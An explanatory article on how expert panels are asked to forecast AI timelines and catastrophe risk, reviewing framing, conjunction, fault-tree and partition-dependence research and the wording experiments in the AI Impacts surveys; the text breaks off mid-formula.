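# How expert panels are asked to forecast AI, and how scenarios and wording change their answers

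## What a forecasting panel is asked, and how

An expert panel on artificial intelligence estimates when future events will happen and how likely they are. Organizers choose members for their knowledge of the field or their record of accurate forecasting. The panels' answers supply most of the figures that people quote on how soon machines will match human workers and how dangerous that would be, and those answers depend partly on the question. In late 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers in what year certain milestones would become 50 percent likely. The answer was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 56-year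 gap is hard to explain. The researchers who ran the survey do not claim to explain it, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

An elicitation protocol is the whole procedure that produces a panel's forecast: the wording, answer format, background material, order of steps, feedback, incentives, and the arithmetic that combines the answers into one. A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change in presentation that adds no relevant information.

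### Subjects and formats

Panels mostly forecast timelines (when AI will reach some level of ability), takeoff speed (how fast it will improve, especially once it is near human level) and catastrophe (how likely it is to do enormous harm). The questionnaire behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers all three. The answers constrain one another. For example, if a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2098, it would have only two years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, though weaker systems might be able to cause one earlier.

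Organizers use four main formats:

- A one-off survey puts a questionnaire to a large sample once, and the organizers may repeat it years later with a new sample.
- A tournament gives forecasters a common set of questions over weeks or months, usually lets them argue with each other, and rewards accuracy.
- A Delphi study collects anonymous expert ratings in several rounds and shows the participants a summary of the group's answers between rounds.
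- A standing panel returns to the same members at regular intervals, which makes it possible to see who has changed their mind.

The AI Impacts surveys ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The best-known standing panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a monthly record of what experts and the public believe about AI. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

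These groups differ in membership as well as format. AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has published at six leading AI venues, whatever their specialty, while nearly all the Delphi participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. When two panels disagree, the cause may be who was asked or how they were asked. Separating the two requires randomly assigning different wordings to members of the same panel.

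### From the definition to the published number

A protocol starts by defining the event, and definitions of "catastrophe" differ widely between projects. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and two of the three versions of its question set no deadline. The Delphi study set the bar at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, according to MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives its deadline as 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. That is about 800 million people, some 800 times the Delphi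 study's threshold for deaths. Because the events differ so much, it means very little that the median researcher in one project and the experts in another both arrive at figures around 10 percent.

Even with a careful definition, respondents may picture different things. AI Impacts concedes in the *FAQ* on its survey methods that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to other terrible outcomes. Better definitions would not end all disagreement either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates and risk. Language models drafted this RAND review, and the researchers checked it.

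Organizers also choose the units and the answer options. They can name a year and ask how likely the milestone is by then, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing, or name a probability and ask for the year, the fixed-probabilities framing. A forecaster with a settled view would give consistent answers to both, so someone whose 50 percent year is 2040 should answer "50 percent" to a question about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The scale can also distort forecasts of rare events. A person who thinks in whole percentages cannot express a one-in-a-million chance, and rounding it up to 1 percent makes it ten thousand times too high. Answer options matter too, because people tend to divide probability roughly equally among the listed options (partition dependence) and often judge an event more likely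 once someone has listed the ways it could happen (unpacking).

Respondents also read background material before they answer, which may be a bare definition or may include data, earlier forecasts or a scenario (a written description of a possible future). This material can anchor their answers, pulling them toward a number or description they have already seen. AI Impacts provides little of it. Its 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it did link to earlier surveys. AI Impacts argues that the linked pages put little weight on extinction. That is a fair answer to the concern that the links attracted people alarmed about AI, but a weaker one to the concern about anchoring on dates, because the 2016 abstract behind one of the links is entirely about timelines. Earlier questions can also influence later answers. Half of the 2023 respondents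 went through everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the first mention of extinction.

AI Impacts first tests its questions on people who talk aloud as they answer, which exposes misreadings that a completed form would hide. In the survey itself, it sends most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, and to avoid confusion it gives each person either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout. Because it assigns wordings at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be sampling noise must come from the wording. No respondent answers the same timeline question both ways, so the design can show that the group is inconsistent, but not whether a given researcher would notice and correct the conflict if the two questions appeared side by side.

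Participants in a one-off survey get no feedback between answers. In the Delphi study, which ran for three rounds in late 2025, participants saw their peers' reasoning and could revise their ratings, according to IDM. A peer's argument may contain a fact that a participant had missed, but the group's average can act as an anchor even when no argument accompanies it. Anonymity protects junior participants from the influence of famous ones, but it doesn't weaken this anchoring. Convergence between rounds could therefore reflect better judgment, drift toward the middle, or both.

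Scoring becomes possible once the outcome is known. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters can expect their best score by reporting exactly what they believe. The most common is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 10 percent chance. Her expected score is:

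- if she reports 10 percent: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- if she reports 30 percent: 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13

In general, if she believes *p* and reports *q*, she expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on her report, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. But reporting 1 percent when she believes 0.1 percent worsens her expected score by only 0.009², or about 0.00008, so this rule gives her almost no reason to take care over rare disasters, where a factor of ten may matter most.

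Forecasters also cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored yet, so they give forecasters no feedback. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main defects. One workaround is intersubjective resolution, which scores a forecast against what a panel later says instead of against a measurement. This gives people a reason to answer carefully today, but it rewards them for predicting other people's opinions, and it would not penalize errors from a framing effect that moves the whole panel.

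The last step is to aggregate the answers. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five forecasters answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 15.6. If the most worried forecaster drops from 60 to 20, the mean falls to 7.6 and the median stays at 5. Answers to the 2024 AI Impacts survey are skewed in the same way. For its general question about extinction or disempowerment, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3 percent and a median of 10. A wording that further alarms only the people who are already alarmed would therefore raise the mean without changing the median. Because people like round numbers, a median can also stay at 5 percent for years and then jump to 10 after a fairly small change of opinion.

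Forecasts of dates require more analysis than single probabilities. Each respondent to the AI Impacts timeline questions gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). An analyst who chooses a different type of curve can get a different headline date from the same answers.

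### Framing and learning

A panelist may change her forecast after reading a scenario because she learned of a risk she had missed, or because the scenario made a familiar risk more vivid. Suppose she gives a 3 percent chance to an AI-caused disaster by 2030, having considered only engineered viruses. She then reads a scenario in which an automated attack shuts down hospitals and power stations across a continent. She judges that this new risk adds 2 percentage points and raises her forecast to 5 percent. A second panelist, who had already included cyberattacks in his 3 percent, reads the same scenario and also moves to 5 percent because he finds it vivid. His change is a framing effect and hers is not, although the text and the size of the change are identical.

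Whether a scenario informs or misleads its readers depends on what they had already taken into account, so nobody can tell from the scenario alone. An organizer can find out part of this by asking forecasters, before they see the scenario, to write down the routes they have already considered. The selection of scenarios also matters. If a booklet describes ten ways to disaster that are new to the reader, and none of the ways people might prevent one, it can leave the reader better informed about each item but with a less accurate view overall.

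AI Impacts has some indirect evidence on how reflection affects these answers. In 2023, researchers who had previously given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the full sample. AI Impacts reports that those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If 5 percent were only a first reaction to the question, one would expect lower figures from those who had thought about it longer. But the comparison is between different people, and worried researchers have more reason to think about the subject, so it cannot show how reflection would change any one researcher's answer.

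Three tests apply to any protocol: whether equivalent wordings produce consistent answers, whether the probabilities add up, and whether accuracy improves. Randomly assigning panelists to different wordings provides the first test, but only if the wordings really are equivalent, and people dispute whether questions about tasks and questions about occupations are.

Forecasts add up if no part is rated more likely than the whole, and if outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility total 100 percent. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in a general version, a version limited to cases where humans are unable to control the systems, and a version limited to the next 100 years. Neither limited version should receive a higher probability than the general one. Risks that overlap can total more than 100 percent without error, because several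 could happen at once. In the Delphi study, 18 of the 24 risks came out above 10 percent each, so together they exceed 180 percent, and MIT FutureTech warns against combining them into a single figure.

A panel can pass both of these tests and still be wrong. For example, someone who answers "2042" to every question about timing is perfectly consistent. To learn whether a scenario, a feedback round or a new answer format improves forecasts, an organizer has to give it to a random half of the panel, wait until the questions resolve, and compare the two halves' scores. This works for questions that resolve within a year or two. The most quoted forecasts, about distant dates and disasters, take too long to resolve, so organizers have to assume that a protocol that improves forecasts for next year also improves forecasts for the middle of the century.

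## Experiments on imagining and dividing up the future

Since the 1970s, psychologists have given different groups different descriptions of the same future and compared their answers. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than did those who had imagined a Ford victory. The exercise gave neither group new information about the candidates, so this is close to a pure framing effect.

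Earlier experiments had found that people who explained a hypothetical event then thought it more likely. This was usually attributed to causal connections that an explanation creates in the mind. Carroll suspected a simpler cause, the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. He therefore had some students only imagine the result and others both imagine and explain it. The two groups' answers did not differ.

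In his second experiment, he asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game (one of the prestigious matches after the regular season), but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Perhaps imagining a season changes people's general impression of success more easily than their estimate of the record, which they can work out game by game. If so, the effect of a scenario may depend a good deal on what the organizer then asks people to forecast.

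Derek Koehler reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and offered a different account. To explain or imagine something, he argued, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information, at the expense of the alternatives. Some of the added confidence remains after they drop the assumption. If he is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even without a vivid scenario. That would include a dry conditional question such as "suppose machines can do all research by 2030; what happens to wages?"

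Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) reviewed evidence that people judge an outcome more likely once someone has merely specified it, and that the overestimate is particularly strong after they have imagined or explained it. A panel can't avoid this effect entirely, because it has to name the event it asks about.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) offer some evidence that the students were not just giving the answer the experimenter seemed to want. They asked householders to imagine themselves enjoying cable television, and these householders were more likely to subscribe when a company later offered the service.

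Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) had students imagine catching a fictitious illness. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, the students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, they rated their chances of catching it lower than did students who only read the description. This result favours the availability account, and it means that a scenario readers struggle to picture may make them less worried.

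### Adding a cause to a crisis

Carroll's students could disagree without any of them being wrong, because no rule of probability fixes Carter's chances. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) looked for answers that had to be wrong because they broke the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

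The experiment closest to an expert panel took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the second group's estimate was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in a question about oil consumption and in a study of 245 Canadian undergraduates who judged the risk of a flood.

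| Outcome in 1983 | Judged alone | Added cause | Judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and USSR suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers than ordinary averages do. The effect is weaker for oil. Tversky and Kahneman suggest this is because anyone asked about a collapse in oil consumption thinks of high prices without being told. A scenario should therefore change people's estimates most when it supplies a cause they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

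Tversky and Kahneman tested the same idea with a crime story. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several conclusions the police might reach. One version of the list said that he had killed an employee, and the other added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police". The motive makes the statement more specific, so it can't be more probable. Yet 50 percent of the students ranked the version with the motive above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23 percent for the version without it. From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that adding a cause tends to raise the estimate when the cause would explain the event well, seems fairly likely on its own and isn't obvious in advance, which are the qualities competent scenario writers look for.

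It is easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to judge how likely both are together. Suppose an analyst thinks that an invasion of Poland has a 1 percent chance, and that an invasion would lead to a break in relations 20 percent of the time. The chance of both is then 0.2 percent. But the 20 percent comes to mind first, and Tversky and Kahneman propose that the mistake happens because this figure acts as an anchor and pulls the final answer upward.

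The two groups in the Istanbul experiment contained different people, so no individual gave two inconsistent answers. The second group's higher estimate could reflect learning if the first group had not thought of Poland. This explanation is hard to accept for these participants, because professional analysts could hardly have overlooked Poland, which had been under martial law since December 1981. It is more plausible for a scenario about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

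The charitable reading also can't explain the experiments in which one person saw both statements, as with Linda. Some of those respondents may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answers weren't errors. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading by changing the statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the narrower description higher. They also considered whether students were just choosing the more informative statement, as people do in conversation, but doubted that this was the whole explanation because the error also appeared in numerical estimates and in bets for money.

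Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. In problems about symptoms, practising physicians violated the rule in 91 percent of direct comparisons on average. Training in statistics helped, but only when respondents saw the two statements side by side in a transparent form. Among 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error about Linda with that version. When separate groups saw the two statements, respondents with statistical training did as badly as those without. Like those groups, panelists usually see one version of a question and have nothing to compare it with.

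Some changes of format were much better at reducing errors. In a problem about heart attacks among men in British Columbia, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than for "has had a heart attack". The error rate fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they built their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't measure how often people make this mistake in ordinary forecasting.

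Even people who obey the conjunction rule may misjudge how likely a chain of events is. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, an experiment on rare combinations, subjects as a whole greatly overestimated the combined probability. Those who followed the rule still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities relative to the calculated values.

### Leaving branches off the list

A scenario adds detail to a forecast. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when detail is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often complex systems will fail. The tree in the study was for a car that won't start, and it had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all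 other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches.

People who saw the full tree put an average of 7.8 cases under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had given those three branches 39 cases between them, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They put most of the missing cases under the branches still shown. Experienced mechanics did better, but they too raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people thought it more important, although it covered the same faults.

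Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of the starting system if nobody mentions it. The second is ambiguity, since someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably file an ignition fault under "other engine problems". The third is credibility. People may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, in which case it is sensible for them to base their answers on it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An organizer could reduce ambiguity by writing clearer categories, but could address availability only by getting people to think of more causes.

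In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a comparison of experts and laymen, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't fully allow for what the tree left out. AI forecasters have a weaker reference point. Mechanics have seen many cars fail to start, and that experience can partly correct their answers, but no one has experienced a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

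The fault trees show that too little detail can also mislead people. In the Istanbul experiment, extra detail produced an estimate that was too high by the rules of probability, but with the fault trees, the people given less detail made the error because they neglected causes that weren't listed.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Koehler brought these results into a single model in *Support Theory* (1994). Their main move was to attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

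P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A forecaster's probability depends only on the ratio of her support for one outcome to her support for the other. If her support for an AI catastrophe is 1 and her support for no catastrophe is 9, she gives catastrophe a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent.

Now suppose that the organizer replaces "a catastrophe" with three routes to one: an engineered virus, an attack on infrastructure, and loss of control over AI systems. These have support of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, which adds up to 1.8. The support for the alternative is still 9, so her answer becomes 1.8/10.8, or about 17 percent. Each route has less support than "a catastrophe" had, but together they have more because she did not think of every route, or did not give each one its full weight, when she was asked only about "a catastrophe".

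In the same model, spelling out the alternative lowers the forecast. If the organizer lists ways people might prevent a catastrophe, and this raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 12, a forecaster who hasn't seen the three routes to catastrophe gives 1/13, or about 8 percent. If she sees both lists, she gives 1.8/13.8, or about 13 percent. So the same person, with the same knowledge, can honestly answer 8, 10, 13 or 17 percent, depending on what the organizer has spelled out.

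Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. With only two possibilities, the judged probabilities added up to 100 percent, as the formula requires. With more than two, they added up to more than 100 percent. This pattern is called subadditivity because the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts.

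The formula shows why. Suppose there are three possible futures, each with support of 1. When a forecaster considers the first, the other two are grouped as "anything else", and this vague description might have support of only 1.4 instead of 2. She then gives the first future a probability of 1/2.4, or 42 percent. If she does the same for the second and third, her total is 125 percent. *Support Theory* also reports that subadditivity is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities, which fits the improvement Tversky and Kahneman got by asking about 100 men.

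The theory describes how judgments change but does not establish which one is accurate. Researchers cannot observe support directly and must infer it from the probabilities people state, so the numbers in the example are only an illustration.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Most of these experiments used students and problems that took a few minutes. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tried scenarios on people who studied world politics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on about twenty years of forecasts by 284 experts. He divided them by style of thinking into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves. In the main study, the foxes forecast more accurately.

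Many consultants recommend scenarios for experts who are too sure of themselves. Tetlock tested this advice in experiments described in the book's chapter on the limits of open-mindedness. He asked participants to imagine different futures for Canada, including ones in which Quebec seceded, and for Japan, where the economy might recover or decline. They worked through more specific versions of these futures and how each could come about, then judged how likely each one was.

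As support theory would predict, the probabilities rose when people considered the futures in detail, and for outcomes that excluded each other they summed to well over 100 percent. The exercises confused the foxes, who were the better forecasters, but had little effect on the more confident hedgehogs. A hedgehog with a firm theory of Canadian politics could dismiss most of the stories as impossible, while a fox could see how each might happen and raised its probability without lowering the others enough. Tetlock found no gain in accuracy to offset this incoherence.

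He found a similar pattern in judgments about the past. Specialists considered how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended more violently. Some considered this possibility as a whole, while others considered it in parts, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and conventional or nuclear war. Those who considered the parts thought a more violent ending had been more likely, and the foxes' judgments again changed more.

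This is a concern for AI panels because organizers recruit superforecasters for their accuracy, and accurate forecasters tend to think like foxes. The people with the best records may therefore also be especially easy to sway with a well-made scenario. That inference comes from research on political experts, who usually have less practice than superforecasters at checking that their probabilities add up. Forecasters who check will notice a total of 150 percent if all the futures are on one page, but they have no total to check if the organizer asks about only one.

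### A pull towards equal shares

In the experiments described so far, a longer list may change people's answers by reminding them of something. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that the number of answer options also has its own effect, called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every option an equal probability, as someone who knew nothing would, and then adjust for what they believe. The adjustment is usually too small.

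To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose a forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, but her answer is a weighted average of that belief (three quarters) and an equal split among the options (one quarter).

- With two options, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the equal share is 50 percent. She answers 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20 percent.
- With one catastrophe option and four kinds of safe outcome, the equal share is 20 percent, and she answers 12.5 percent.
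- With three kinds of catastrophe and two safe outcomes, the catastrophes' equal shares total 60 percent, and her answers for them total 22.5 percent.

Her belief is 10 percent throughout. The one-quarter weight is invented, but Fox and Clemen found the pattern in five studies. It appeared both when the options were separate events and when they were ranges of a continuous quantity, as when an organizer asks whether something will happen before 2030, between 2030 and 2040, or later. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. In the last study, even top experts in decision analysis, the profession that designs such questions, showed it.

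They also reconsidered the fault trees. Better recall of the listed events, ambiguous categories and the wish to please the experimenter could not fully explain their own results, so a pull towards equal shares may partly explain the answers about the car that wouldn't start. This matters for expert panels because the number of options can still influence an expert who has already thought of every route to a catastrophe and doesn't need reminding. If organizers give different people different sets of options, they can at least estimate this bias and subtract it, which is harder to do for the effect of a vivid story.

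A question's wording may suggest a set of options even when the organizer doesn't list them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of 2003 work by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, describes how this can happen. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week may think of two cases, hotter and not hotter, and start from a probability of one half. If they are asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start from one seventh, even though the question means the same thing. Many questions about AI have this ambiguity. For example, "will AI cause a catastrophe this century?" suggests two cases, while "in which decade, if any, will AI cause a catastrophe?" suggests about ten.

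### When detail lowers an estimate

Unpacking sometimes lowers a probability instead of raising it. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) asked people how likely it was that someone would die of disease. Some people saw a version that listed unusual examples first: pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. They gave a lower probability than those who saw only "disease". Listing typical causes, such as heart disease and cancer, made little difference, presumably because people had already thought of them.

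This contradicts the original version of support theory, in which spelling out an event can't reduce its support. People appear to judge the whole category partly by the examples in front of them, so weak examples make the category seem less likely. For a panel on AI risk, a list that opens with far-fetched routes to disaster could therefore produce lower estimates than no list.

There is also evidence that scenarios help, mostly when people consider several of them and start out overconfident. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they worked with multiple scenarios. Their ranges tended to be wider afterwards. This is normally an improvement, because people usually make such ranges too narrow, and the true value falls outside them far more often than they expect. Schoemaker, who knew Tversky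 and Kahneman's results well, argued that the detail in scenarios makes unlikely futures seem more plausible than they should, and that this bias offsets people's tendency to ignore such futures.

Schoemaker's findings and Tetlock's are easier to reconcile than they seem. A manager who widens her range for next year's sales gives more probability to very high and very low figures, just as Tetlock's foxes gave more probability to unusual futures. This helps only forecasters who had given those outcomes too little probability. Schoemaker's measure was also less strict, because a range can widen without breaking any rule, whereas separate probabilities have to add up to 100 percent. Before using scenarios with a panel, an organizer would want to know whether its members have been overconfident, which scored forecasts on short-term questions can show.

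## The AI Impacts surveys: tasks, occupations, years and probabilities

AI Impacts randomly assigns question wordings in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, so all four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024) are also experiments on how wording changes answers. The respondents are the specialists whose forecasts the press quotes, whereas most laboratory studies of framing used students.

### Who answered

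For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of those who had published there the year before, and 738 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger third round. The team collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent of the working addresses. AI Impacts describes the 2016 response rate as somewhat higher.

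For the December 2024 round, Portfolio.hu reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. The organizers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses. They published the results in September 2026, when the newest answers in the series were about 21 months old.

In 2023 the team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded much more often, so the team then offered the money to everyone. They also looked up public details for samples of people who did and did not respond. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. People in Asia were a little less likely to respond than others, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fuller response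 might have made the forecast date slightly earlier. According to Portfolio.hu, the organizers think staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

These gaps in the sample affect the forecasts more than the comparison of wordings. People who didn't respond could distort the comparison only if they would have reacted to the wording differently from those who did.

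### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some participants when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every occupation (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The first milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

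The table shows the year in which the group's combined forecast reached 50 percent. The dates for the 2016 to 2023 surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the 2024 survey come from Portfolio.hu. The last column compares the two waits, counted from the survey year.

| Round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations as a multiple of wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
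| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The wait for occupations is still about four times the wait for tasks, although the gap between the two dates has fallen by almost half since 2022. Both waits have shortened at a similar rate, so the two groups of researchers disagree as much as before in relative terms. The early occupation dates are also less reliable, because only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023.

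Machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts.

One possible explanation for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts is that the two definitions describe different events. Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as a framing effect, but the definition of HLMI they quote is a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". If AI Impacts had used that definition, a long gap would be reasonable, because automating most jobs to an average standard is much easier than automating all of them to a better one. But AI Impacts' definition covers every task, so this reasoning doesn't apply to its surveys. Respondents could still expect a gap if they took "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of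 work and believed that jobs also involve judgment and responsibility that nobody would list as a task.

Grace and colleagues suggest, based on interviews with test respondents, that some people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The survey provides a partial check on this, because it asked respondents in the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs, the category closest to AI research, came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. If physical work were the main obstacle, one would expect building trades to rank higher.

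The earlier questions are a more promising explanation. Respondents in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job that would be automated especially late, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just put the last job in 2090 can't consistently say 2047 for all of them. The HLMI group didn't do this exercise and may have answered without thinking about the hardest cases. If so, the occupations group's later date could be the better considered of the two.

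The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier (after trimming extreme answers) and the average date for all occupations about 38 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers barely changed. This suggests that answers about all jobs depend largely on the hardest job, although the margins of error are wide. In 2023 every respondent in the occupations group was asked the same preliminary questions, so the data can't show how they would have answered without them. An organizer could test this by giving the preliminary questions to only a random half of that group.

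Respondents might also have misread "feasible". Both definitions include the instruction to ignore adoption, but people may forget it more easily when they think about jobs, which bring to mind unions, licences and customers who prefer a human. A fixed delay for adoption would move every date by the same number of years, but in 2023 the gap between the task and occupation forecasts was 10 years at 10 percent probability (2027 and 2037) and 69 years at 50 percent. So this explanation works only if respondents were very unsure how long adoption would take, or disagreed widely about it.

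A smaller difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a major war could reasonably give a later date for occupations, but a large share of researchers would have to expect a very long interruption to produce a 69-year gap. The time horizons also differed slightly for half of the respondents, because the HLMI question asked about the next 40 years while other questions asked about the next 50. This was an old mistake that AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would remain comparable.

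### Three answers and a curve

Half of the respondents get fixed years and estimate the probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (40 instead of 50 for HLMI). The other half get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

Grace and colleagues turn each person's three answers into a continuous curve by fitting a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, and it has two adjustable numbers: a shape *k* and a scale θ, measured in years. The probability that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is

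F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with *u* running from 0 to t/θ

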